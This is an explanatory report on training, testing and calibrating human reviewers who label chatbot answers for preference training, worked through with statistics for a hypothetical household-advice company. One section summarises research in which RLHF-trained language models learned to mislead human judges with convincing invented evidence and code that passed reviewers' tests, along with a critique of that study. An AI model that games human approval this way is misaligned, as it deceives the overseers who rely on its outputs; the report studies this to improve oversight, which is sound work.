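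The company also tests version 1.1, which includes new wording for the other 12 comparisons, on 200 new, randomly chosen comparisons. Disputes over wording fall from 24 to 8, a drop of 8 percentage points, give or take 5. No clause causes more than two of these disputes, reviewers match the specialists more often than before, and the editor has ruled on the one dispute about safety. The company then stops revising the guidance and updates any gold items about doses to match version 1.1.

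The same fault would have taken much more work to fix if the company had found it during production. Suppose reviewers had already labelled 8,000 comparisons for accuracy, and a search for names of medicines and words such as "dose" and "tablet" found 600 that the new clause might affect. Relabelling those would take 120 hours, compared with 1,600 for all 8,000. The company would also have to read a random sample of the other 7,400, because a parent who asks "how much can I give her?" may use none of the search words.

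## Training reviewers and setting the qualification test

The household company has 50 candidates and 40,000 accuracy labels to collect. It must teach the candidates to apply version 1.1 of its guidance and then decide who may label the real data. It uses gold items for both. In training, candidates label an item and then see the correct answer and the reasons for it. In the qualification test, they label new items without help, and the company scores their labels.

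### Explained gold items

Suppose a user asks: "My smoke alarm chirps once a minute. Can I take the battery out tonight and sort it out at the weekend?" Response A says yes, because a chirp means a low battery and not a fire. Response B also blames the battery, but tells the user to replace it tonight. After choosing, the candidate reads this note:

> B is much better. The rule is to choose the safe answer when only one is safe, and A leaves the home without an alarm for several nights. People choose A because it is right about the chirp and tells the user what they hoped to hear.

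The last line addresses the reasoning that misled candidates who chose A. Candidates should enter their own choice and reason before they see the note, since almost any answer looks obvious afterwards.

The company should pair this item with one where the cautious answer is wrong. A user might ask the same question about a wireless doorbell. Response A says removing the battery is harmless, and Response B wrongly warns that a low battery can start a fire, so A is better. Without such an item, candidates might learn to choose whichever answer sounds more careful, much as the crowdworkers studied by Parmar and colleagues copied patterns from their examples.

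Twenty explained items could cover every rule in the rubric, the main rulings and a few pairs that deserve "no difference". At six minutes each, they take two hours. With an hour to read the guidance and an hour to discuss mistakes, training takes four hours per candidate. At $25 an hour, training all 50 candidates costs $5,000.

### Older forms of the same training

Testing companies have long used a similar process to train people who score school essays. Experienced teachers read a sample of real essays and agree on a score for each. Some of these essays become anchor papers, which illustrate each score and come with a written explanation. New scorers study the anchor papers, score practice sets, and then score a qualifying set. Only those who match the agreed scores often enough go on to actual scoring.

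Psychologists developed a similar method, frame-of-reference training, for managers who rate employees. Trainees learn which aspects of a job to rate and what counts as good, average or poor behaviour on each. They then rate practice examples, often on film, and hear how their ratings compare with those of experts, and why. The aim is for all managers to judge by the same standard rather than by their own ideas of a good employee.

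Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, combined earlier experiments and found that this training raised accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations on average. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated the analysis and put the gain at 0.50. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater is more accurate than 69% of untrained raters with a gain of 0.50, and 80% with a gain of 0.83.

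These results support training with explained examples and feedback, but much of the evidence comes from laboratory studies that tested students soon after training. The experiments also measured accuracy as closeness to the experts' ratings, so the training suits only the household company's accuracy reviewers.

### Two rounds with seven reviewers

Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) describe their reviewer training in unusual detail in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*. They studied whether chatbots' replies to people seeking mental-health support encourage dependence on the chatbot. Three clinical experts wrote the scoring manual and agreed on gold answers. Seven graduate students in clinical psychology and related programmes then learned to apply the manual.

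The seven reviewers scored a set of items alone, attended a workshop about their disagreements, and then scored a different set alone. The table shows how often each reviewer's scores matched the experts' scores.

| Reviewer | Before the workshop | After the workshop | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 81.2% | 82.8% | +1.6 |
| R2 | 76.6% | 80.2% | +3.6 |
| R3 | 72.7% | 78.7% | +6.0 |
| R4 | 75.6% | 76.4% | +0.8 |
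| R5 | 70.8% | 78.6% | +7.8 |
| R6 | 68.3% | 76.1% | +7.8 |
| R7 | 69.9% | 69.0% | −0.9 |

The researchers excluded R7. The other six gained 4.6 points on average and reached 78.8%. With R7 included, the average gain is 3.8 points and the final figure is 77.4%, so a small part of the published result comes from excluding R7.

R6 had the lowest score in the first round, slightly below R7, but improved by almost eight points after the workshop. Dropping only the lowest scorer before the workshop would have been a mistake, because it would have removed R6 and kept R7. The household company should therefore give candidates feedback and a second set of items before it rejects anyone.

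The workshop may not explain all of the gains. Nobody did both rounds without it, so practice or easier items could account for some of the improvement. People with low first scores also tend to do better the next time, because part of a low score is bad luck. Each reviewer gave about 400 scores per round, so the margin of error for an individual's change is about six points. Only R5 and R6 changed by clearly more than that. The real margins are wider because the 400 scores came from only five user messages, each with five replies and 80 scores.

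After the workshop, the six matched the experts on 87% of scores about the user's message, 78% of those about the reply, and 73% of yes-or-no questions about risks in the reply. Badawi and colleagues suggest that the yes-or-no scores were low because some risks were rare, but rarity lowers chance-corrected agreement, and these are raw match rates. Part of the difference comes from the scoring rule, which counted neighbouring points on the scale as a match for six of the 20 questions, none of them yes-or-no. A company that compares results by topic to decide where reviewers need more training should first check that it scored every topic equally strictly.

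Writing the manual and calibrating the experts took 40 hours, and training the reviewers took 15. Together these account for a quarter of the project's 218 hours of human work and 38% of its $10,528 cost. A larger project would spread the cost of the manual over more labels.

### When onboarding is rushed

Paid reviewers often describe much hastier onboarding. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who produce AI training data for "You Could Be Next", a March 2026 report for The Verge and New York Magazine. 凤凰网's Chinese translation, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), describes a woman called Katya who accepted work from Mercor, a company that sells such data. Her task was to judge whether chatbots followed instructions and used a suitable tone. The onboarding call was scheduled for 45 minutes after she signed the contract, on a Sunday evening, and she worked until she had to sleep.

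Another worker, Chris, turned off his time-tracking software while he read the task instructions so that he would look faster. A retail specialist had eight hours for each task, then five, then three and a half. After the cuts, she began asking chatbots for help, which the data companies forbid. Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) quotes another passage from the report, in which workers waiting for tasks ask how long the work will last so they know whether they can sleep.

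In the magazine Longreads, Ruth Fowler describes how four platforms hired and fired her on seven projects between February and April 2026. She sometimes queued on a 24-hour video call to discuss a task with a reviewer. Mercor told the magazine that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible" when projects change.

These accounts can't show how common such conditions are. Many of the workers were writing rubrics or difficult prompts instead of comparing answers, and people with bad experiences may be more willing to talk. But the accounts show how a company can undo its own training. If it pays only for quick labels, reviewers lose money when they stop to read a ruling. A reviewer who passed the test when rested may also perform worse at midnight. The household company should pay for the four hours of training and for time spent reading new rulings, and base its time limits on the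 pilot.

### Writing the answer key

The test needs items that no candidate has seen. Some of the 50 have already worked on the pilot or on the test of version 1.1, so the company can't reuse comparisons from either.

Two specialists should label each gold item separately. Suppose each item has two possible answers and each specialist is wrong on 5% of items, independently of the other. They will disagree on 9.5% of items (2 × 0.05 × 0.95) and both be wrong on 0.25%. If the company resolves or drops the items they disagree on, about one in 360 of the remaining answers will be wrong, compared with one in 20 from a single specialist. The real error rate will be higher if the two trained together or rely on the same outdated handbook.

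Candidates' answers can also reveal faults in the test. In the study by Badawi and colleagues, the experts' answer was the most common answer among reviewers, or tied for it, in 84% of cases. In the other 16%, most reviewers may have been wrong, or the experts may have been. If candidates who do well on the rest of the household test keep missing one item, the company should have a specialist check that item before counting it against them.

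The mix of test items should resemble production. If every pair has an obvious winner, a weak reviewer may get 95% of them right, and a pass mark of 16 out of 20 will exclude almost no one who reads the answers. A test with obvious winners does suit the ordinary users who judge tone, because it checks their attention without testing their taste. The company could show them ten pairs in which one answer is about a different subject, and require nine correct choices. Someone who clicks at random would pass about 1% of the time, and someone who chooses correctly on 98% of pairs would pass about 98% of the time.

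The accuracy test also needs some pairs of equivalent answers and some cautious answers that are wrong. The company must decide in advance how to score the five-point scale. Since it plans to train on the direction of each preference, it could count a label as correct if the reviewer picked the right winner, and report mistakes about strength separately.

Candidates may share answers with each other. A reviewer who is right 70% of the time has a 24% chance of scoring at least 16 out of 20. If that reviewer knows five of the answers in advance, the chance rises to 52%. Drawing each test at random from a large pool of questions makes leaked answers less useful.

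### Published pass marks

The projects that describe their tests differ in the questions they use and where the answers come from. OpenAI's researchers could make exceptions to InstructGPT's pass marks. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of chatbots, describes four tests for the people who wrote and compared answers. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) tested people who chose the better of two images made for the same prompt. Hazra and colleagues, who studied AI tutors, also set a minimum score.

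| Project | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Flag sensitive text and rank outputs | About 75% agreement with the researchers |
| InstructGPT | Write answers | About 6 out of 7 |
| *Llama 2*, test 1 | Grammar, reading and writing, in 50 minutes | 90% on the first part, then an average of 4 on the other two |
| *Llama 2*, test 2 | 42 questions, covering sensitive topics, ranking and two written answers | 80% agreement, and 4 out of 5 for the written answers |
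| *Llama 2*, test 3 | 31 questions on grading and ranking answers | Agreement with the team on more than 26 |
| *Llama 2*, test 4 | Write answers to at least 6 of 18 prompts | An average above 4 |
| Ma and colleagues | Choose the better image in 20 pairs | 16 correct |
| Hazra and colleagues | Qualification test for judging risk categories | 80% |

A percentage pass mark means little unless you know how clear the test items are. Two OpenAI researchers agreed with each other on 73% of summary comparisons. Meta's third test requires at least 27 correct answers out of 31, and someone who matched the answer key 73% of the time would pass only 5% of the time. A pass mark that high makes sense only if the test's developers agree with each other on nearly all the items.

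The image test raises the same problem. Ma and colleagues drew its 20 pairs from a pool of 600, which 20 professional artists had labelled with a "convergence rate" of 80%. They don't define the rate in detail. If it means that the average artist chose the majority's image in 80% of pairs, an average artist would have only a 63% chance of passing the test on the first attempt, even though the artists supplied the answers.

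Each additional test also rejects more good candidates. If good candidates have an 85% chance of passing each of four tests, and the results are independent, only 52% of them pass all four. Meta had a reason to test writing because it needed people who could write. The household company's reviewers only compare answers and give short reasons, so a test of writing style would reject people who could do the job.

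### The error rates of a 16-of-20 test

A test of 20 items is a small sample of a reviewer's work, and luck has a large effect on the score. If a candidate labels each item correctly with probability p, independently, the chance of scoring at least 16 out of 20 is:

P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 16 to 20

Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k items the candidate gets right.

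| True accuracy | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 85% | 83% |
| 90% | 96% |

Someone who guesses between two answers will almost always fail the test, but the test is much worse at distinguishing a weak reviewer from a good one. A reviewer who scores exactly 16 could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

Suppose 25 of the company's candidates are 70% accurate and 25 are 85% accurate. About 6 of the weak candidates and 21 of the good ones pass, so about 6 of the 27 people who start work are weak. About 4 good candidates fail.

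The test helps less if most candidates are already good. With 45 good candidates and 5 weak ones, it rejects about 8 good people and 4 weak ones, and one weak reviewer still gets through. A company that recruits carefully may therefore lose more from a short test than it gains.

Allowing a second attempt raises the pass rate more for weak candidates than for good ones. If the second test uses fresh items, a weak candidate's chance of passing rises from 24% to 42% (1 − 0.76²), and a good candidate's rises from 83% to 97%. About 35 of the 50 candidates would then pass, including 10 or 11 weak ones. With three attempts, a weak candidate passes 56% of the time. Retakes are already part of hiring for this work. Contrary Research reports in a profile of Mercor that candidates may retake the company's AI-run interview up to three times.

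This calculation assumes that candidates learn nothing between attempts. If feedback raises a candidate from 70% to 85%, a second chance is justified, as it was for R6. The company can allow for both possibilities by retraining the candidate, giving them a longer test, and counting only the new score.

Mistakes in the answer key hurt careful reviewers most. Suppose a tenth of the answers on a two-option test are wrong. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time gets a mark for being right where the key is right, and also for being wrong where the key is wrong:

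0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The reviewer's expected score falls from 90% to 82%, and their chance of getting at least 16 out of 20 falls from 96% to 72%. A perfect reviewer would score only 90%. The formula assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to errors in the key. A reviewer who shares the specialists' misconception would gain marks from it.

### Longer tests and a separate mark for safety

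Halving the effect of luck on the test score requires four times as many items, as with the pilot's margin of error. For a reviewer who is 85% accurate, the standard deviation of the score is eight percentage points with 20 items and four with 80. The pass mark in the table stays at 80%.

| Items | Weak candidates (70%) who pass | Good candidates (85%) who fail |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24% | 17% |
| 40 | 11% | 14% |
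| 60 | 6% | 11% |
| 100 | 2% | 7% |

The chance of failing a good candidate falls slowly because 85% is close to the pass mark. Lowering the mark would let more good candidates pass, but also more weak ones.

A 60-item test takes six hours at six minutes per item, and the company can judge many candidates on fewer items. It could start everyone on 20. Those who score 18 or more pass, and those who score 13 or less fail. The rest label another 40 and need 48 correct out of all 60. Under these rules, 8% of weak candidates pass and 11% of good ones fail, almost the same as on the full test. About 57% of candidates take the extra items, so the average test has 43 items.

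An overall score can still hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose 4 of 20 items concern safety, and a candidate guesses on those but gets 90% of the others right. That candidate has a 73% chance of reaching the pass mark of 16 and going on to judge whether a repair could electrocute someone. The company needs a separate safety mark, based on enough items to be reliable. If it required correct answers on just four safety items, a candidate who judges safety correctly 95% of the time would still fail 19% of the time.

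With 12 safety items and one mistake allowed, the results are more useful:

| Accuracy on safety items | Chance of at least 11 out of 12 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3% |
| 70% | 9% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 95% | 88% |
| 98% | 98% |

Half of these items should have an answer that looks dangerous but is safe, so that a candidate can't pass by calling everything unsafe. Since a good candidate can still fail, the company could explain the mistakes and offer one more attempt with 12 new items. The second attempt raises the chance of passing from 88% to 99% for a candidate who is 95% accurate on safety, and from 9% to 16% for one who is 70% accurate.

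If the household company gives the safety part only to candidates who pass the general part, and the two results are independent, about 22 of the 25 good candidates will qualify. If the weak candidates are also 70% accurate on safety, fewer than one of them is expected to qualify. Testing takes about 250 hours of candidates' time and costs a little over $6,000. At six minutes each, the 40,000 labels will cost about $100,000 and give each of the 22 reviewers about 180 hours of work.

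### Choosing people who resemble the authors

When developers base a qualification test's answer key on their own preferences, the test selects people who share those preferences. InstructGPT's test was partly intended to do this, and Meta's third test likewise passed people "who agreed with our preferences". High agreement later in such a project partly reflects whom the developers hired.

Even a few questions about taste can greatly affect who passes a qualification test. Suppose a test has 15 items about facts and five about style, the pass mark is 16 out of 20, and the product team prefers the shorter answer on all five style items. Two candidates each have a 90% chance of getting any factual item right. One shares the team's taste and has a 90% chance of matching it on each style item. The other likes longer answers and has a 40% chance. The first passes 96% of the time and the second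 51%, although they are equally good at judging accuracy.

Ma and colleagues used a test of this kind, admitting only candidates who matched the artists' choices. Once admitted, reviewers worked under "no fixed acceptance standard", because the researchers considered preference subjective. The labels therefore come from people whose taste resembled that of professional artists. That may be what a company wants for judging images, but the resulting score reflects the preferences of a narrower group than "human preference" suggests.

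Training and selection can produce the same agreement rate. A trained reviewer may prefer long answers but still apply a rule that favours short ones, while a reviewer selected for liking short answers may never have noticed the rule and may make mistakes when it changes. Reviewers' written reasons for their choices help distinguish the two.

The company should remove any item from the accuracy test that can't be settled using the rubric and a source. It should also check which candidates fail each item. If most candidates from one country miss a question about electrical wiring, they may know a different wiring standard, and the prompt may need to name the country.

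### Whether qualification tests improve the data

There is little direct evidence that these tests lead to better models. Dropping the reviewers with the poorest agreement did not improve Stiennon and colleagues' reward model, and InstructGPT's screened reviewers agreed with one another no more often than its unscreened ones.

Ma and colleagues report that average convergence rose from 59.9% in an earlier dataset to 76.5% in their own, which used the test. But their dataset also included newer image models and high-quality photographs. Choosing between a good photograph and a poor generated image is easy, so agreement might have risen without the test.

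The result from Stiennon and colleagues is weaker evidence against qualification tests than it seems, because removing labels differs from hiring better reviewers. Suppose 21 reviewers are 85% accurate and 6 are 70% accurate, all make random mistakes, and each labels the same number of items. The information in their labels grows roughly with the number of reviewers multiplied by (2a − 1)², where a is their average accuracy. This is zero when reviewers guess between two answers.

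| Reviewers whose labels the company uses | Relative information |
|---|---|
| 21 good and 6 weak | 10.8 |
| 21 good, with the weak ones' labels removed | 10.3 |
| 27 good | 13.2 |

Removing the weak reviewers' labels does slightly more harm than good, because someone who is right 70% of the time still adds information. Replacing these reviewers with good ones before production would add about 22%. If the six weak reviewers were guessing, keeping their labels would lower the total to 8.0, so removing those labels would help. The calculation doesn't cover reviewers who all make the same mistake. In that case, removing their labels could improve the reward model even if fewer labels remain.

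A test may also predict only how well someone does at first. In *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of claims checked against Wikipedia, reviewers' early scores predicted how well they agreed at first, but the link mostly faded as the work went on. People learn on the job, and some grow tired or careless. A link is also hard to see among people who all passed, because their scores are so similar and the candidates who failed, whose work might have shown that the test was right, have been excluded.

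The household company can check its general pass mark by paying five candidates who just missed it, but had no trouble with safety, to label 100 comparisons each during the first weeks. Five who passed would label the same comparisons, and specialists would supply the correct answers. None of the labels would go into training. If the two groups do equally well, the company is turning away useful reviewers and can lower the mark. If those who failed are ten percentage points less accurate, the test is measuring something that matters in production. Ten people are too few to settle the exact pass mark, but the trial takes only 100 hours of reviewers' time plus the specialists' work.

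## What calibration can and cannot detect

The household company now has 22 reviewers who have passed its test. It has compared their labels with one another and with the specialists' gold answers. Each comparison reveals a fault only when the fault makes labels differ. If all 22 reviewers make the same mistake on a kind of item that the gold set lacks, agreement and test scores both stay high.

### Faults that make labels differ

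Careless reviewers are easy to find, because their labels match neither the gold answers nor their colleagues' labels. A reviewer who misreads one criterion will mostly fail the items that depend on it, and an unclear rubric clause will make many reviewers disagree on the same topic.

Harsh and lenient reviewers disagree in a regular pattern. Thomas Eckes's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (Council of Europe, 2009) gives an example from a test of German as a foreign language. Two trained raters gave the same score to only 5 of 21 essays. The same rater was more lenient on all of the other 16, though the two ranked the essays fairly similarly.

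In the household project, a strict reviewer would tick "neither is good enough" more often, even if strictness hardly affected which answer won.

A many-facet Rasch model separates a rater's strictness from the quality of the work:

ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − β − α − τk

Here P(k) is the probability that the rater gives score k, θ is the quality of the work, β is the difficulty of the criterion, and α is the rater's severity. The last term, τk, is how hard it is to get score k rather than k − 1. For a single yes-or-no question, β and τ can be set to zero, which leaves quality minus severity. If an answer has a quality of 1, a reviewer of average severity (0) accepts it 73% of the time, a strict one (1) accepts it 50% of the time, and a lenient one (−1) accepts it 88% of the time.

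Eckes applied the model to 18 raters who had scored essays by 307 people. After adjustment for the essays each rater received, the strictest rater's average was 3.00 and the most lenient rater's was 4.23, on a scale from 2 to 5. These raters were specialists with extensive training, so training alone had not made them equally strict. The model can correct the scores for the remaining differences.

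Calibration cannot detect whether the whole group is too strict or too lenient. If every answer's quality and every reviewer's severity rise by 1, the differences between them stay the same, and so do the predictions. Eckes therefore set the average severity to zero, a common choice. Molenaar, Uluman and colleagues likewise define severity as a tendency to give lower scores than other raters. If all 22 household reviewers were too lenient about electrical safety, the model would still estimate their average severity as zero, and the answers would look safer than they are.

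An outside standard can fix the scale. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models rate social media comments for hate speech. They held the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at values estimated from more than 11,000 human raters so that they could measure how strict each model was compared with people. The household company could do the same with answers its specialists have scored. But its results would depend on the specialists, and any mistake they shared with the reviewers would stay hidden.

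High agreement between raters can also hide a scale that does not work. On a working scale, "strongly agree" has a higher threshold than "agree". When Sachdeva and Boudol fitted a scale to the language models' ratings alone, the points for violent content were out of order, even though the models agreed with one another on that question (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758).

Most Rasch models also give each rater one severity level for all ratings. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that this may be unrealistic when raters are biased towards some of the people they rate. A reviewer who is strict about wiring and lenient about medicines would look average.

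### When every reviewer makes the same mistake

Suppose each reviewer picks the better answer 90% of the time, except on the 30% of pairs where the longer answer is worse. On those pairs, each reviewer picks the longer answer 90% of the time. Reviewers' mistakes are otherwise independent.

| | Other pairs (70%) | Longer answer is worse (30%) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two reviewers | 82% | 82% | 82% |
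| Accuracy of one reviewer | 90% | 10% | 66% |
| Accuracy of a majority of three | 97% | 3% | 69% |

Two reviewers agree when both make the usual choice or both depart from it, so agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% on either kind of pair. With the sides shuffled, Cohen's kappa would be about 0.64, which is "substantial" on the common verbal scale. Accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%, so about a third of the labels are wrong, and the agreement figures would not show this.

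Extra reviewers hardly help. Among 20,000 comparisons, the longer answer would be worse in 6,000. One reviewer would get 5,400 of those wrong, and a majority of three about 5,830. The majority does better overall only because it corrects random mistakes on the other 14,000. Even with a hundred reviewers per comparison, accuracy would be only 70%.

Reviewers who favor longer answers score 90% on the gold items if these include no pairs in which the longer answer is worse. Each reviewer then has a 96% chance of getting at least 16 out of 20 right. If the longer answer were worse in six of the 20 pairs, the same share as in the real data, that chance would fall to 3%. The test can therefore detect this bias only if whoever chose the items thought of it or drew them at random from production.

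These reviewers may be choosing by length instead of judging the answers. If the longer answer is better in the other 70% of pairs, someone who picked the longer answer 90% of the time without reading either would produce the same table.

A check by specialists can expose the problem even if nobody suspects length. On 100 random comparisons, they would find the reviewers right about 66 times, give or take 9, rather than the 90 expected from the gold items. This works as long as the specialists are not swayed by length themselves.

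### Reliability and validity

Harvey and colleagues describe this as the difference between reliability and validity. A reliable measurement gives the same result when repeated, and a valid one measures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable but not valid. Agreement between reviewers is one kind of reliability, and a reviewer's agreement with their own earlier labels is another. The reviewers in the example would score 82% on both.

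Harvey and colleagues list several kinds of validity, which suggest different checks for the household project.

| Kind of validity | Question | Household check |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the labels look right? | A specialist reads a sample |
| Content | Do the criteria cover everything that matters? | An electrician looks for dangers that the rubric leaves out |
| Convergent | Do the labels match another sound measure? | Compare them with plumbers' own choices |
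| Predictive | Do they predict a related result? | See whether users who followed the preferred answer solved the problem |
| Discriminant | Do they follow something that should not matter? | See how well length alone predicts the labels |

Assume again that the longer answer is better in the other 70% of pairs in the example. A program that always picked the longer answer would then match 90% of the labels. If the reviewers had been 90% accurate on every pair, it would match only about two-thirds. The company needs the two-thirds figure as a baseline because longer answers are sometimes better.

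Eight of the ten researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed looked through samples of labels to see if they seemed right, but usually didn't record the results. Some thought labels were valid if they produced an accurate predictive model. That reasoning is circular when the test labels come from the same reviewers. A reward model that had learned only to prefer length would predict 90% of the example's labels.

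### Evidence that reviewers are misled

Features other than length can also stand in for quality. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether confident wording hides mistakes. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer either assertively or cautiously, and asked crowdworkers to mark errors in the answers. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

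The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, partly because cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, though this may be because good answers sound more assertive. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks are not strictly unbiased.

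An attention check would not have caught this. In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed an answer to a different prompt, and crowdworkers correctly rated it lower more than 97% of the time. They also agreed fairly well about factual errors, with an AC1 of 0.64. But they marked the misplaced answers as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither quality depends on the prompt. The researchers suspect that people form a general impression and let it influence each judgement.

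Psychologists call this the halo effect. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, explain that people tend to believe text that is easy to read. They recommend splitting an answer into single facts and checking each one. Of the 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals, nine used rating scales based on people's impressions to measure whether a model's answers were correct and complete.

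Training may teach a model to exploit such impressions. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how people judged the output of small language models before and after training. In one task, 35 people read a model's argument for one of two answers to a question about a long passage, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

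The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. One was a general model trained on votes from Arena, and the other was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, because people in a pilot had mostly relied on simple tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong judgements, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
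|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely made the models more accurate, but people approved of their outputs more often. After training, the arguments contained more convincing invented evidence, and faulty programs passed all the tests that reviewers wrote. Reviewers used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540), so they had not become lazier. Error rates rose for most reviewers (71% to 90%, depending on the setting), which rules out a few gullible people as the cause.

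In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the original paper's experiment. They found that the code cut the reading passages so short that 86–88% of questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could reward a persuasive argument but not check whether it was right. One of the original researchers replied that this followed earlier work in which human judges had not seen the whole text either, but the critics answer that those judges had other help.

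When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model, training with the general reward model raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. They did not repeat the human review or rerun the other two settings. They accept that training on human approval can create a reason to mislead people, but doubt that the experiment shows how often ordinary training does so.

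Their criticism is strong on that point, but paid and motivated reviewers still accepted most of the wrong arguments once a model had learned to sound convincing, which is the result that matters most for calibration. The three-minute time limit also explains part of the result. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,750 words, which would take 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Even before the model was trained, reviewers did only slightly better than guessing.

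More recent work supports this. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, which could hide factual errors. They also reported an overwhelming mental load. *Confirmation bias* (2025) covers two studies of people checking AI answers and treats people's tendency to favour what they already believe as an obstacle to human oversight.

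The models in the experiments by Hosking, Wen and their colleagues are weak by current standards. Today's chatbots make fewer mistakes, so a reviewer who trusts a fluent answer will be right more often. But the remaining mistakes are probably harder to see, and those are the ones a company that buys preference labels wants reviewers to catch.

The order of the responses can also affect which one reviewers prefer. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), reviewers preferred the second response in 41.6% of comparisons and the first in 36.5%. The researchers could not tell whether reviewers favoured the response they had read last or whether stronger models had written more of the second responses. Showing some pairs in both orders would have separated the two explanations. If all reviewers see the same order, a shared preference for one position raises their agreement.

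A written rule can counter some of these habits. Wang and colleagues report that the guidance for HelpSteer3-Preference told reviewers to slightly prefer the shorter of two responses they considered tied. But this rule only helps reviewers who notice that the answers are equal, and a reviewer who already believes the longer answer is better won't notice.

### Labels without a settled preference

All of this assumes that reviewers have a judgement to report. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that reviewers sometimes don't have one and answer anyway because the task requires it. The researchers sort labels into four types.

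| Type | What happened | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person had no preference and answered anyway | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The person formed a view on the spot from whatever stood out | Improve the question and interpret with care |
| Measurement artifact | The task confused the person, or they misread it | Fix the task or screen reviewers |
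| Genuine preference | The person holds a real view, perhaps a weak one | Use it for training |

The researchers looked for unstable answers in two datasets in which people gave scores out of 100. People scored chatbot responses in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms. The researchers found pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. 20% of the PRISM pairs and 36% of the PluriHarms pairs were inconsistent.

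They then classified 44 cases from PRISM in which a person had given clearly different scores to an identical prompt and response. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artifacts and one a genuine but unsettled view. One person had scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another had scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

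These 44 cases were all inconsistent to begin with, so they don't show what share of ordinary labels are non-attitudes. The 36% for PluriHarms is also too high as a measure of instability, because some of the similar prompts differed in how harmful they were. Among prompts with the same meaning, 17% of score pairs differed by more than 30 points.

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of participants also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half did. Removing highly inconsistent participants changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A company that treated inconsistency as random noise would miss this effect.

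The new verdicts aren't necessarily better. Someone who scores nearly every prompt above 90 can almost never differ from their own earlier score by 15 points, and so will look both consistent and strict. Removing people also shrinks the panel, which alone would change some narrow majorities. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves a reward model.

Defenders of current practice reply that a choice that varies can still carry information. If a reviewer picks A 75% of the time, the preference is weak, and the Bradley-Terry model converts it to a score difference of ln 3, or about 1.1. The researchers accept this for preferences that people construct from relevant considerations. They object when there was no preference, or when the choice depends on something the chatbot should not learn.

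The household company can separate some of these cases by swapping the order. One reviewer might pick A 75% of the time in either order. Another might always pick A when it comes first and half the time when it comes second, which also averages 75%. Only the first reviewer has shown a preference for A that does not depend on the order.

Inattention is a simpler explanation for unstable labels, but it does not seem to explain all of the instability. The researchers report that inconsistency persisted among people who had passed attention checks, and that it varied with wording and topic.

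Repeated items cannot reveal a reviewer who consistently interprets a term differently from others. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as something the user can act on. Each reviewer can still label a repeated item the same way every time. Eckes cites similar findings for experienced essay raters, some of whom gave most weight to vocabulary and syntax and others to correctness or fluency.

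In the household project, one reviewer might take "useful" to mean complete and another might take it to mean easy to start on. Their labels will differ, but the company can't tell why from the numbers alone. It can look for groups of reviewers who agree on most items but split on one type, then ask them to talk through a few choices aloud. If all reviewers share an unintended reading, there will be no split, and the company can discover the problem only by asking for their reasons or comparing the reviewers with the specialists.

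### Missing knowledge, effort on the day and AI tools

Reviewers who lack knowledge often don't realise it. If none of the 22 has ever wired a switch, they may all accept instructions that an electrician would reject. None will then choose "could not check", so the company won't send the comparison to a specialist. Specialists should therefore look at some comparisons on which reviewers agreed and raised no doubts. If 2% of those contain a danger that everyone missed, a sample of 200 has a 98% chance of including at least one.

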